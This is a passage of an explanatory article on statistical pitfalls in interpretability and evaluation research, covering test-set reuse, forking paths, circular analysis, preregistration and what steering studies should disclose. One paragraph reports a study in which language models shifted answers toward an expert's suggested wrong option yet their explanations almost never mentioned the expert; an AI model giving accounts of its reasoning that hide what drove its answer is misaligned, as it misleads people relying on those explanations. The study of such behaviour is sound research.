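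By the end, the loops' estimates of their accuracy were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions while true accuracy fell slightly. The overstatement was also large when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from already good instructions, and in GEPA, the prompt optimizer that Giummarra and colleagues studied. The table gives average gains with 16 selection questions.

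| System and task | Gain on the selection questions, in points | Gain on 600 other questions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Loop from good instructions, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop from good instructions, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points in all five cases.

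Hu and Tang tested several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, and none reliably improved the final result over simply keeping whatever scored better. One rule required a statistically significant improvement (McNemar's test). Another chose a rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also scored better on the other half. A third adjusted each measured gain using results from a pilot study. With 16 questions, the split-half rule ended 1.6 points below simple acceptance on average and the adjusted rule 2.1 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test did worse on TREC, where it ended 7.4 points below simple acceptance with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12.3 points below with a 7-billion-parameter one. On 16 questions, a rewrite can pass that test at the 5% level only if it corrects at least five answers, a gain of 31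 points, so the rule also rejects most real improvements.

A separate audit did remove the average bias from the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, but that is still as large as many real gains, so they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions. A script that searches over layers and steering strengths could run the same audit.

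### When reuse makes a test stricter

Hu and Tang noticed that after a loop had accepted one lucky rewrite of the instructions, later gains were overstated less. This is probably because later rewrites had to beat the lucky score. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, turn this effect into a formal test. A developer picks the best of several models on a set of questions, trains it further, and wants to know whether the updated version is better. The original model's score on those questions is probably too high, because the model was picked for that score. Comparing the two versions on the same questions therefore tends to understate the improvement. Reusing the questions also halves the work per question, because the developer already has the original model's answers.

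Their test counts b, the number of answers that the update corrects, and c, the number it makes wrong. If the update had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c fair coin tosses. At the 5% level, an update that corrects 12 answers and makes 3 wrong passes (p = 0.018), but one that corrects 10 and makes 4 wrong fails (p = 0.09). Chen and Li prove that the chance of accepting an update that does not help stays below 5%, even though the same questions were used to choose the original model.

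They tried this on 48 groups of models for Banking77, where half of the updates were designed to help and half to do harm. With 256 new evaluations, they accepted 22 of the 24 helpful updates when reusing questions and 21 when using fresh ones, and accepted no harmful updates either way. On a second task, forming inflected words, they accepted 26 of 32 helpful updates with reuse and 28 with fresh questions. Neither approach was clearly more accurate in these two studies. In an analysis of 112 earlier groups, where all the updates had helped, they accepted 99 with reuse and 86 with fresh questions. Reuse seems most valuable when improvements are modest and there are too few fresh questions to detect them.

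The proof requires the developer to fix the training recipe, data and random seed of every possible update before seeing the selection questions. Hu and Tang's loops break this condition because they choose among several rewrites using the same questions. A researcher also breaks it by reading the winner's mistakes and designing a new steering vector to correct them. The guarantee covers only one update, so errors can build up over a series of updates.

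Reusing the questions on which a steering vector was chosen favours that vector, because it was chosen partly through luck on them. This makes the test stricter when a researcher compares a modification planned in advance with the vector, but more lenient when they compare the vector with the unsteered model.

### Keeping count of looks

A researcher who expects to use a test set more than once should log every look at it, recording the date, the configuration, what they saw and what they changed afterwards. Reading steered answers counts as a look, and usually reveals more than a score does. Hearing from a colleague that one layer "seemed to work better" also counts. Readers can use the log to distinguish a single sweep of 50 configurations from 50 successive adjustments, which can have very different consequences.

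It also helps to decide in advance how many times the held-out set will be used and to choose the significance threshold for that number, as in the table for the Generic Holdout. Testing configurations in groups allows more comparisons within that limit. Dwork and colleagues showed in their first paper that the number of items needed can be kept proportional to the number of rounds in which results shape the next questions, while growing only logarithmically with the number of questions. Comparing 20 configurations at once is therefore safer than trying them one after another and adjusting each time.

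When several groups use one benchmark, the organisers can keep a private test set. Kaggle mixes public and private items and releases the private scores only when the competition ends. An interpretability benchmark could do the same by running submitted probes or steering vectors on hidden questions, and a single laboratory could ask someone outside the project to hold the data. The private set has to be large enough to be informative. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, the public leaderboard used 5,793 queries and a private check used 45. The top system on the public leaderboard had an average rank of third or fourth on the private check, depending on the measure, but with 45 queries it is hard to tell whether the drop was due to overfitting or noise.

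Once the researcher has used up the allowed looks at the held-out set, a fair test requires new questions. These may be harder or easier than the old ones, and the new ImageNet images do seem to have been harder, so a lower score does not by itself show overfitting. The researcher should also run the unsteered model and the earlier configurations on the new questions, then compare gains over the unsteered model instead of raw scores.

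## Choices guided by the data without a sweep, and how to fix them in advance

A researcher can avoid a sweep, look at the test set only once, and still report an inflated result. Suppose the researcher steers three models with one fixed configuration, finds that one gives garbled answers and no gain, and reports the average for the other two. Dropping the garbled model is reasonable, but if it had shown a large gain, the researcher might have kept it and discarded only the garbled answers. If steering does nothing and each model's gain has an independent standard error of 3.2 points, always dropping the model with the lowest gain gives the other two an average gain of 1.3 points.

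### One analysis, many possible analyses

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have a multiple-comparisons problem. A p-value is defined over imagined repetitions of the study in which there is no effect. They write the test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analysis choices, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. The p-value is correct if the researcher fixes φ beforehand. If the researcher makes some of those choices after seeing the data, the test is T(y; φ(y)). The researcher still runs only one test, but other data would have led to a different one, with its own chance of a false positive.

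One of their examples is a study by Beall and Tracy (2013), which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink shirts as women at other points in the menstrual cycle. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test this hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But several different analyses could have tested it. A difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days, while a similar study published in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have used the second comparison and truthfully said they were following the literature.

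Three two-way choices like these allow eight analyses. If the eight results had independent errors and the researcher always ended up with the most favourable one, a test at the 5% level would give a false positive 34% of the time. The real rate is usually lower, because analyses of the same data tend to agree and researchers don't always choose the most favourable. Calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is minor when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

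### Forks in interpretability research

Steering and probing studies involve many such choices. A researcher who finds that steered answers are evasive may redefine "honest" as "asserting nothing false". Another who finds an effect on log-probabilities but not on accuracy may decide that accuracy was too coarse. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), measuring effects in logits instead of probabilities can change which components of a model look important. Each choice may be right, but the results are biased if the researcher would have kept the original definition or measure after a good result.

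In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) disclose several such choices. They first asked whether language models share a human habit of taking more risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. The answer was ambiguous, so they asked instead whether a model internally represents the difference between the two kinds of loss. They excluded two incomplete combinations of model and temperature. They also analysed some steering results twice, once with all usable answers and once with only those containing exactly two whole numbers, as the prompt required.

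Walsh and Barkett built a direction from 756 training pairs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, and it distinguished paper outcomes from settled ones on new prompts. Steering towards "settled" raised the average bet at all four strengths they tried, by 7 to 15 Swiss francs on a scale of 1 to 1,000. They concluded that the direction did not reliably control betting, because steering the opposite way also raised the average bet, by 12 francs, and the median change was zero every time. Without those two checks, they could have reported a consistent effect. Prompts that lay further along the direction also drew larger bets (p < 0.00001), but this association nearly vanished after they controlled for features of the prompts such as topic and amount (p = 0.78).

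Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and rule for outliers, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. Vaccaro argues that such experiments are especially vulnerable to such selection because they have the flexibility of psychology experiments and cost only pennies per run.

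### Choices not made and queries made

Forking paths differ from adaptive reuse of a test set in that the problem comes from analyses the researcher never ran but would have run on other data, rather than from queries the researcher made. A log of every look at the test set would contain only one entry, so it would not reveal the problem. Adding noise to answers or limiting queries would not help either, because the researcher needs only one full view of the results.

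The mathematics is nearly the same, though, because the earlier argument about 50 yes-or-no answers also counted configurations that the researcher never reached. For forking paths, k in that formula is the number of analyses the researcher could have ended up running, depending on the data. With 817 questions, going from one possible analysis to eight raises the largest error in an accuracy, at 95% confidence, from 4.8 points to 5.9. A short, known list of forks therefore does limited harm, but researchers seldom know how long the list is, because each choice seems at the time to be the only sensible one.

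### Is it fair to count analyses that nobody ran?

Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, compares this reasoning to making a choice in our universe and then having to account for other choices in alternative universes. Rubin accepts that forks raise the error rate in the Neyman-Pearson approach to statistics, which judges a test by how often it would be wrong over many repetitions. One remedy is to halve the significance threshold for each two-way fork, so that two forks turn 0.05 into 0.0125. The other is a Fisherian or Bayesian approach, in which only the test and sample that occurred matter. Rubin judges preregistration (recording the analysis plan before seeing the data) to be ineffective.

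If the data influenced which test was run, considering only that test doesn't remove the bias. When a researcher picks the better-looking of two measures, its score tends to be too high, whichever school of statistics the researcher follows. A Bayesian can correct for this with a sceptical prior, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of prior. Gelman and Loken illustrate this with an experiment on extrasensory perception in which students guessed the position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time. A prior that treats every success rate as equally likely gives a probability above 99% that students can really do better than chance.

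Halving the threshold for each fork is a sound safeguard against known forks, but it cannot account for unnoticed ones. Preregistration helps, although a registered plan can still contain forks, such as "drop any model that garbles more than 10% of its answers". Once such a rule is written down, a permutation test can apply it to every shuffle and measure the error rate of the whole procedure. Testing on new data also answers much of Rubin's objection, because it compares the result with a second measurement that was actually made.

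### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued over a similar problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers often picked the voxels that showed an effect, then used the same data to report how large that effect was. Interpretability researchers make the same mistake when they choose attention heads by their effect on a set of prompts and then report the effect on those same prompts.

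*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) reports that many published correlations between brain activity and personality were higher than the accuracy of the measurements should allow. If a personality test has a reliability of 0.8 and a scan 0.7, even a perfect relationship should produce a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had chosen their voxels, and got answers for 53. In 28 of those (53%), the researchers had picked voxels for their correlation with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

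Vul and colleagues simulated 10 people with 10,000 voxels of pure noise each and kept the voxels with a significant positive correlation (p < 0.01). With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.7 to pass, so the selected voxels had an average correlation of at least 0.7 although no relationship existed. Selection can also create a false contrast between groups or tasks. In one study, activity in a brain region had a correlation of 0.88 with jealousy in men and −0.03 in women, but the researchers had chosen the location for its correlation in men. Interpretability researchers could make the same error by choosing heads for their effect on one task and then showing, on the same prompts, that the heads matter less for another.

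Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called the practice "double dipping" and found it in 57 of 134 fMRI papers (42%) published in five leading journals in 2008. Another 20 papers gave too little detail to judge. In one demonstration, they chose voxels using all the data before splitting it into training and test halves. A classifier could apparently tell which of two tasks people were doing with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75%, which was still significant, for the kind of object people were looking at. They stressed that affected papers were not necessarily wrong, since the distortion might be small or the main claim might not depend on the distorted result.

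Some of the researchers whom Vul and colleagues had criticised disputed the diagnosis. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that searching the whole brain for significant correlations is a valid one-step method for finding where a relationship exists. They said that the figures from the selected voxels only describe what the search found, and that Vul and colleagues had asked about this description in their survey rather than about the test. They accepted that the correlations were overstated, though perhaps by less than Vul and colleagues feared. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations"*, also thought the criticism was overstated and said it amounted to points the field already knew, such as the need to correct for multiple tests.

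If the correction was adequate, this defence holds for the claim that some correlation exists, but not for its size. A strict threshold can even exaggerate the size further. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. To be significant at the 0.001 level, a correlation has to reach about 0.87 with 10 people, but only about 0.32 with 100.

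The problem persists. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular reasoning affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade, although the definition used there also covers presenting known facts as new discoveries. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how double dipping can happen gradually, as researchers alternate for months between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they forget which came first. A dated plan would give them a record of the order in which they ran the plots and tests.

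### Sealing the test data

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) shows that one researcher with a consumer graphics card can fix these choices in advance. The paper tests what a probe can read and what a direction can control in small networks trained on simulated fluid flow, not in language models. In each of three studies, Modgil committed the hypotheses, pass marks and analysis code to a public repository before opening the test data. A frozen script then opened the data once.

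For the second and third studies, the code enforced this rule by loading the test data only if the request came from the frozen evaluation script and the registered plan was in the repository, unmodified. Modgil also recorded a digital fingerprint of every trained model beforehand, so that nobody could swap in a better one. None of the three studies fully met its pass mark.

| Prediction | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
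|---|---|---|---|
| A network trained to predict the flow represents physical quantities better than an untrained one | Clear gains on 3 of 5 quantities, including a measure of vortex structure, and two further criteria | Gains on 3 of 5, without the required one, and both further criteria failed | Not supported |
| Networks that redraw the flow make its overall rotation prominent, and a common training penalty reduces this | Prominence well above an untrained network's, and a reduction of at least 0.20, for both kinds of output | Prominence passed for both, but the reductions were 0.338 and 0.149 | Partially supported |
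| A new design gives separate directions for controlling the strength and the spatial pattern of the flow | Both directions work in at least 4 of 5 new training runs | 3 of 5 | Partially supported |

Each study could have used a looser criterion. Without the clause about vortex structure, the first verdict would have been "partially supported", but a network trained on unphysical motion and one never exposed to motion would also have passed the main criterion. The clause was meant to prevent this mistake. In the third study, a second rule for finding the pattern direction succeeded in the two runs where the registered rule had failed. Counting a success under either rule would have given five successes in five runs, but Modgil reports this as a later observation that does not affect the verdict.

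The second study also shows that fresh test data may not be enough. The networks from the exploratory phase would have passed the test on the same sealed data, with a reduction of 0.262 compared with 0.149 for the new networks. Modgil had formed the hypothesis by studying those earlier networks, so chance effects in their training had helped to suggest it. A claim about a training method therefore needs new training runs as well as new test items.

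### Freezing layers and pass marks for language models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) applied a similar approach to five language models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. It studied errors in which a model writes a minus sign for a plus, or the reverse, in the middle of an otherwise correct calculation. The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and the steering direction. They then fixed those choices, up to six predictions per model, and numerical pass marks before scoring 2,253 new cases.

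Twenty-three of the 29 scored predictions passed. The direction changed between 4% and 93% of wrongly written minus signs on the new cases, depending on the model and the task. The 93% represents 13 of only 14 cases, compared with 8 of 12 in the cases used for choosing. The researchers had correctly predicted that steering would fail on Phi-4, although its sign errors were at least as clearly located in the late layers as any other model's. The overall effect is too large for forking paths to explain, since random directions of the same size changed just 1 of 923 signs.

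Agarwal and colleagues report the six failures openly, but their explanations came afterwards. They attribute Gemma's near misses to the places where they had agreed to measure, and Qwen's one miss to a reversed sign convention, noting that the expected result appears one layer later. Either explanation could be correct, but choosing a later layer after seeing the results is the kind of choice the freeze was meant to rule out, so that choice would need its own test on new cases.

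Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The prompts included a claim that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh assigned each question to a development, selection or test set using a hash, a fixed calculation on the question's identity, so neither chance nor preference could move it later.

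Eftekharizadeh analysed each test set once, with the measures and controls already fixed, and never chose a layer by how well intervening there worked. Eftekharizadeh also didn't tune the steering strength, because raising it until the text changed would have been a search. Eftekharizadeh tried three methods of looking for a causal link and reports them all, including two abandoned during development. None passed its control in the three main models.

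The failure that came closest to passing shows why the control had to be chosen in advance. In one model, a direction for the expert's suggestion had a larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry, for all three random seeds. But a direction built by the same procedure from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. A researcher who chose the control afterwards could have reported the comparison with the random direction as a success. A fourth model did pass on one measure, but the real and control directions had changed its activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this weakness instead of changing the criterion.

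### A general procedure

Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a standard procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on new models.
2. Change the mechanism directly, at several strengths and with controls, and report the size of the effect.
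3. Test whether the claim holds in a different setting with every adjustable setting frozen.

Bugaud tried preregistration on a mechanism in small recurrent networks. The prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks, while 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Reporting the 13 failures matters because if a study tested 15 useless hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing, about half of such studies would produce at least one success.

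Researchers can't train 300 large language models for a test. They can test a claim about one model on new questions and framings instead, but the number of models available, often fewer than ten, limits how well they can test a claim about language models in general.

### Objections to registration

Registration need only cover the final test, so it does not have to discourage exploration. Gelman and Loken say they have often thought of important comparisons in their own work only after looking at the data, and they do not want researchers to stop doing this. Modgil used about 18 hours of computing to explore designs for the third study and 9 to confirm the chosen one, and labelled every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. The larger burden is often having to leave some data untouched. That is easier to accept when new questions are easy to generate, as with arithmetic, than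 when experts have to write them.

Registration also cannot correct a flawed test, although it does rule out convenient changes to the plan. One of Modgil's criteria required an untrained network to score below 0.8. The untrained network scored 0.948 for energy, one of the physical quantities, so no trained network could have passed. In the second study, the training penalty also made the networks about 25 times worse at redrawing the flow, so the drop in prominence may have had nothing to do with how they represent it. Researchers can catch some mistakes by first running the whole analysis on development data, including a case that should pass and one that should fail.

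A more serious problem is that a researcher can register a plan after trying it privately. Modgil ran about 70 pilot experiments before the first registration and discloses them, but the public code cannot reproduce them. Vaccaro's proposed registration template requires researchers to state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Pilots are harmless, and usually improve the test, as long as they don't use the test data. If they do, registration no longer serves its purpose, and a dated file cannot show whether this happened. Anyone could already have run the questions in a public benchmark. Modgil's lock protects only against accidents and temptation, since the person who wrote the code could remove it. It is much safer to generate the test data after registration, as Bugaud's procedure requires, or to have someone outside the project hold it.

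Evidence from psychology suggests registration helps. Vaccaro cites studies that found smaller effects and more null results in preregistered experiments than in others. Part of the difference may be because careful researchers are more likely to register their plans.

### What to disclose and what to ask

Suppose a paper reports that a "candour" vector at layer 18 makes a model 7 points more truthful on 200 held-out questions (p = 0.025). Its authors chose the layer and strength on separate questions, so no sweep has inflated the gain. The table lists what else they should disclose, what a reader should ask, and possible answers.

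| The paper should disclose | A reader should ask | Answer for the candour vector |
|---|---|---|
| Every model, dataset and prompt tried, including in pilots | What is missing from the results, and when did the authors drop it? | They also steered a second model and left it out after seeing no gain |
| The plan, its date, and what it left open | Could the authors have seen the test data before that date? | The plan fixed the layer and strength but not the measure of success |
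| Every change made after seeing test outputs | Would they have made the same change after a good result? | They switched from "truthful and informative" to "truthful" because many steered answers were refusals |
| The rule for excluding answers, and how many it removed | Does the gain survive if excluded answers count as failures? | They removed 20 of 220 questions because the steered answers were unreadable |
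| Failed predictions and controls | Did anyone test the explanations for the failures on new data? | They registered no predictions and ran no control directions |

The paper has at least three forks, so Rubin's adjustment would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, and the result doesn't meet that threshold. The adjustment may be too strict, because the alternative analyses would give largely the same results. The excluded questions are a bigger problem. A gain of 7 points on 200 questions is a net gain of 14 correct answers. If the unsteered model was right on 12 of the 20 excluded questions, counting the unreadable answers as wrong leaves a net gain of 2 in 220, or 0.9 points.

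The vector might still work. To find out, researchers could fix the measure and the exclusion rule in advance, keep both models, and run the same layer and strength on 400 new questions. If steering changes correctness on 20% of questions, a true gain of 7 points on a model would give a significant result about nine times in ten, and a true gain of 3.5 points about one time in three.
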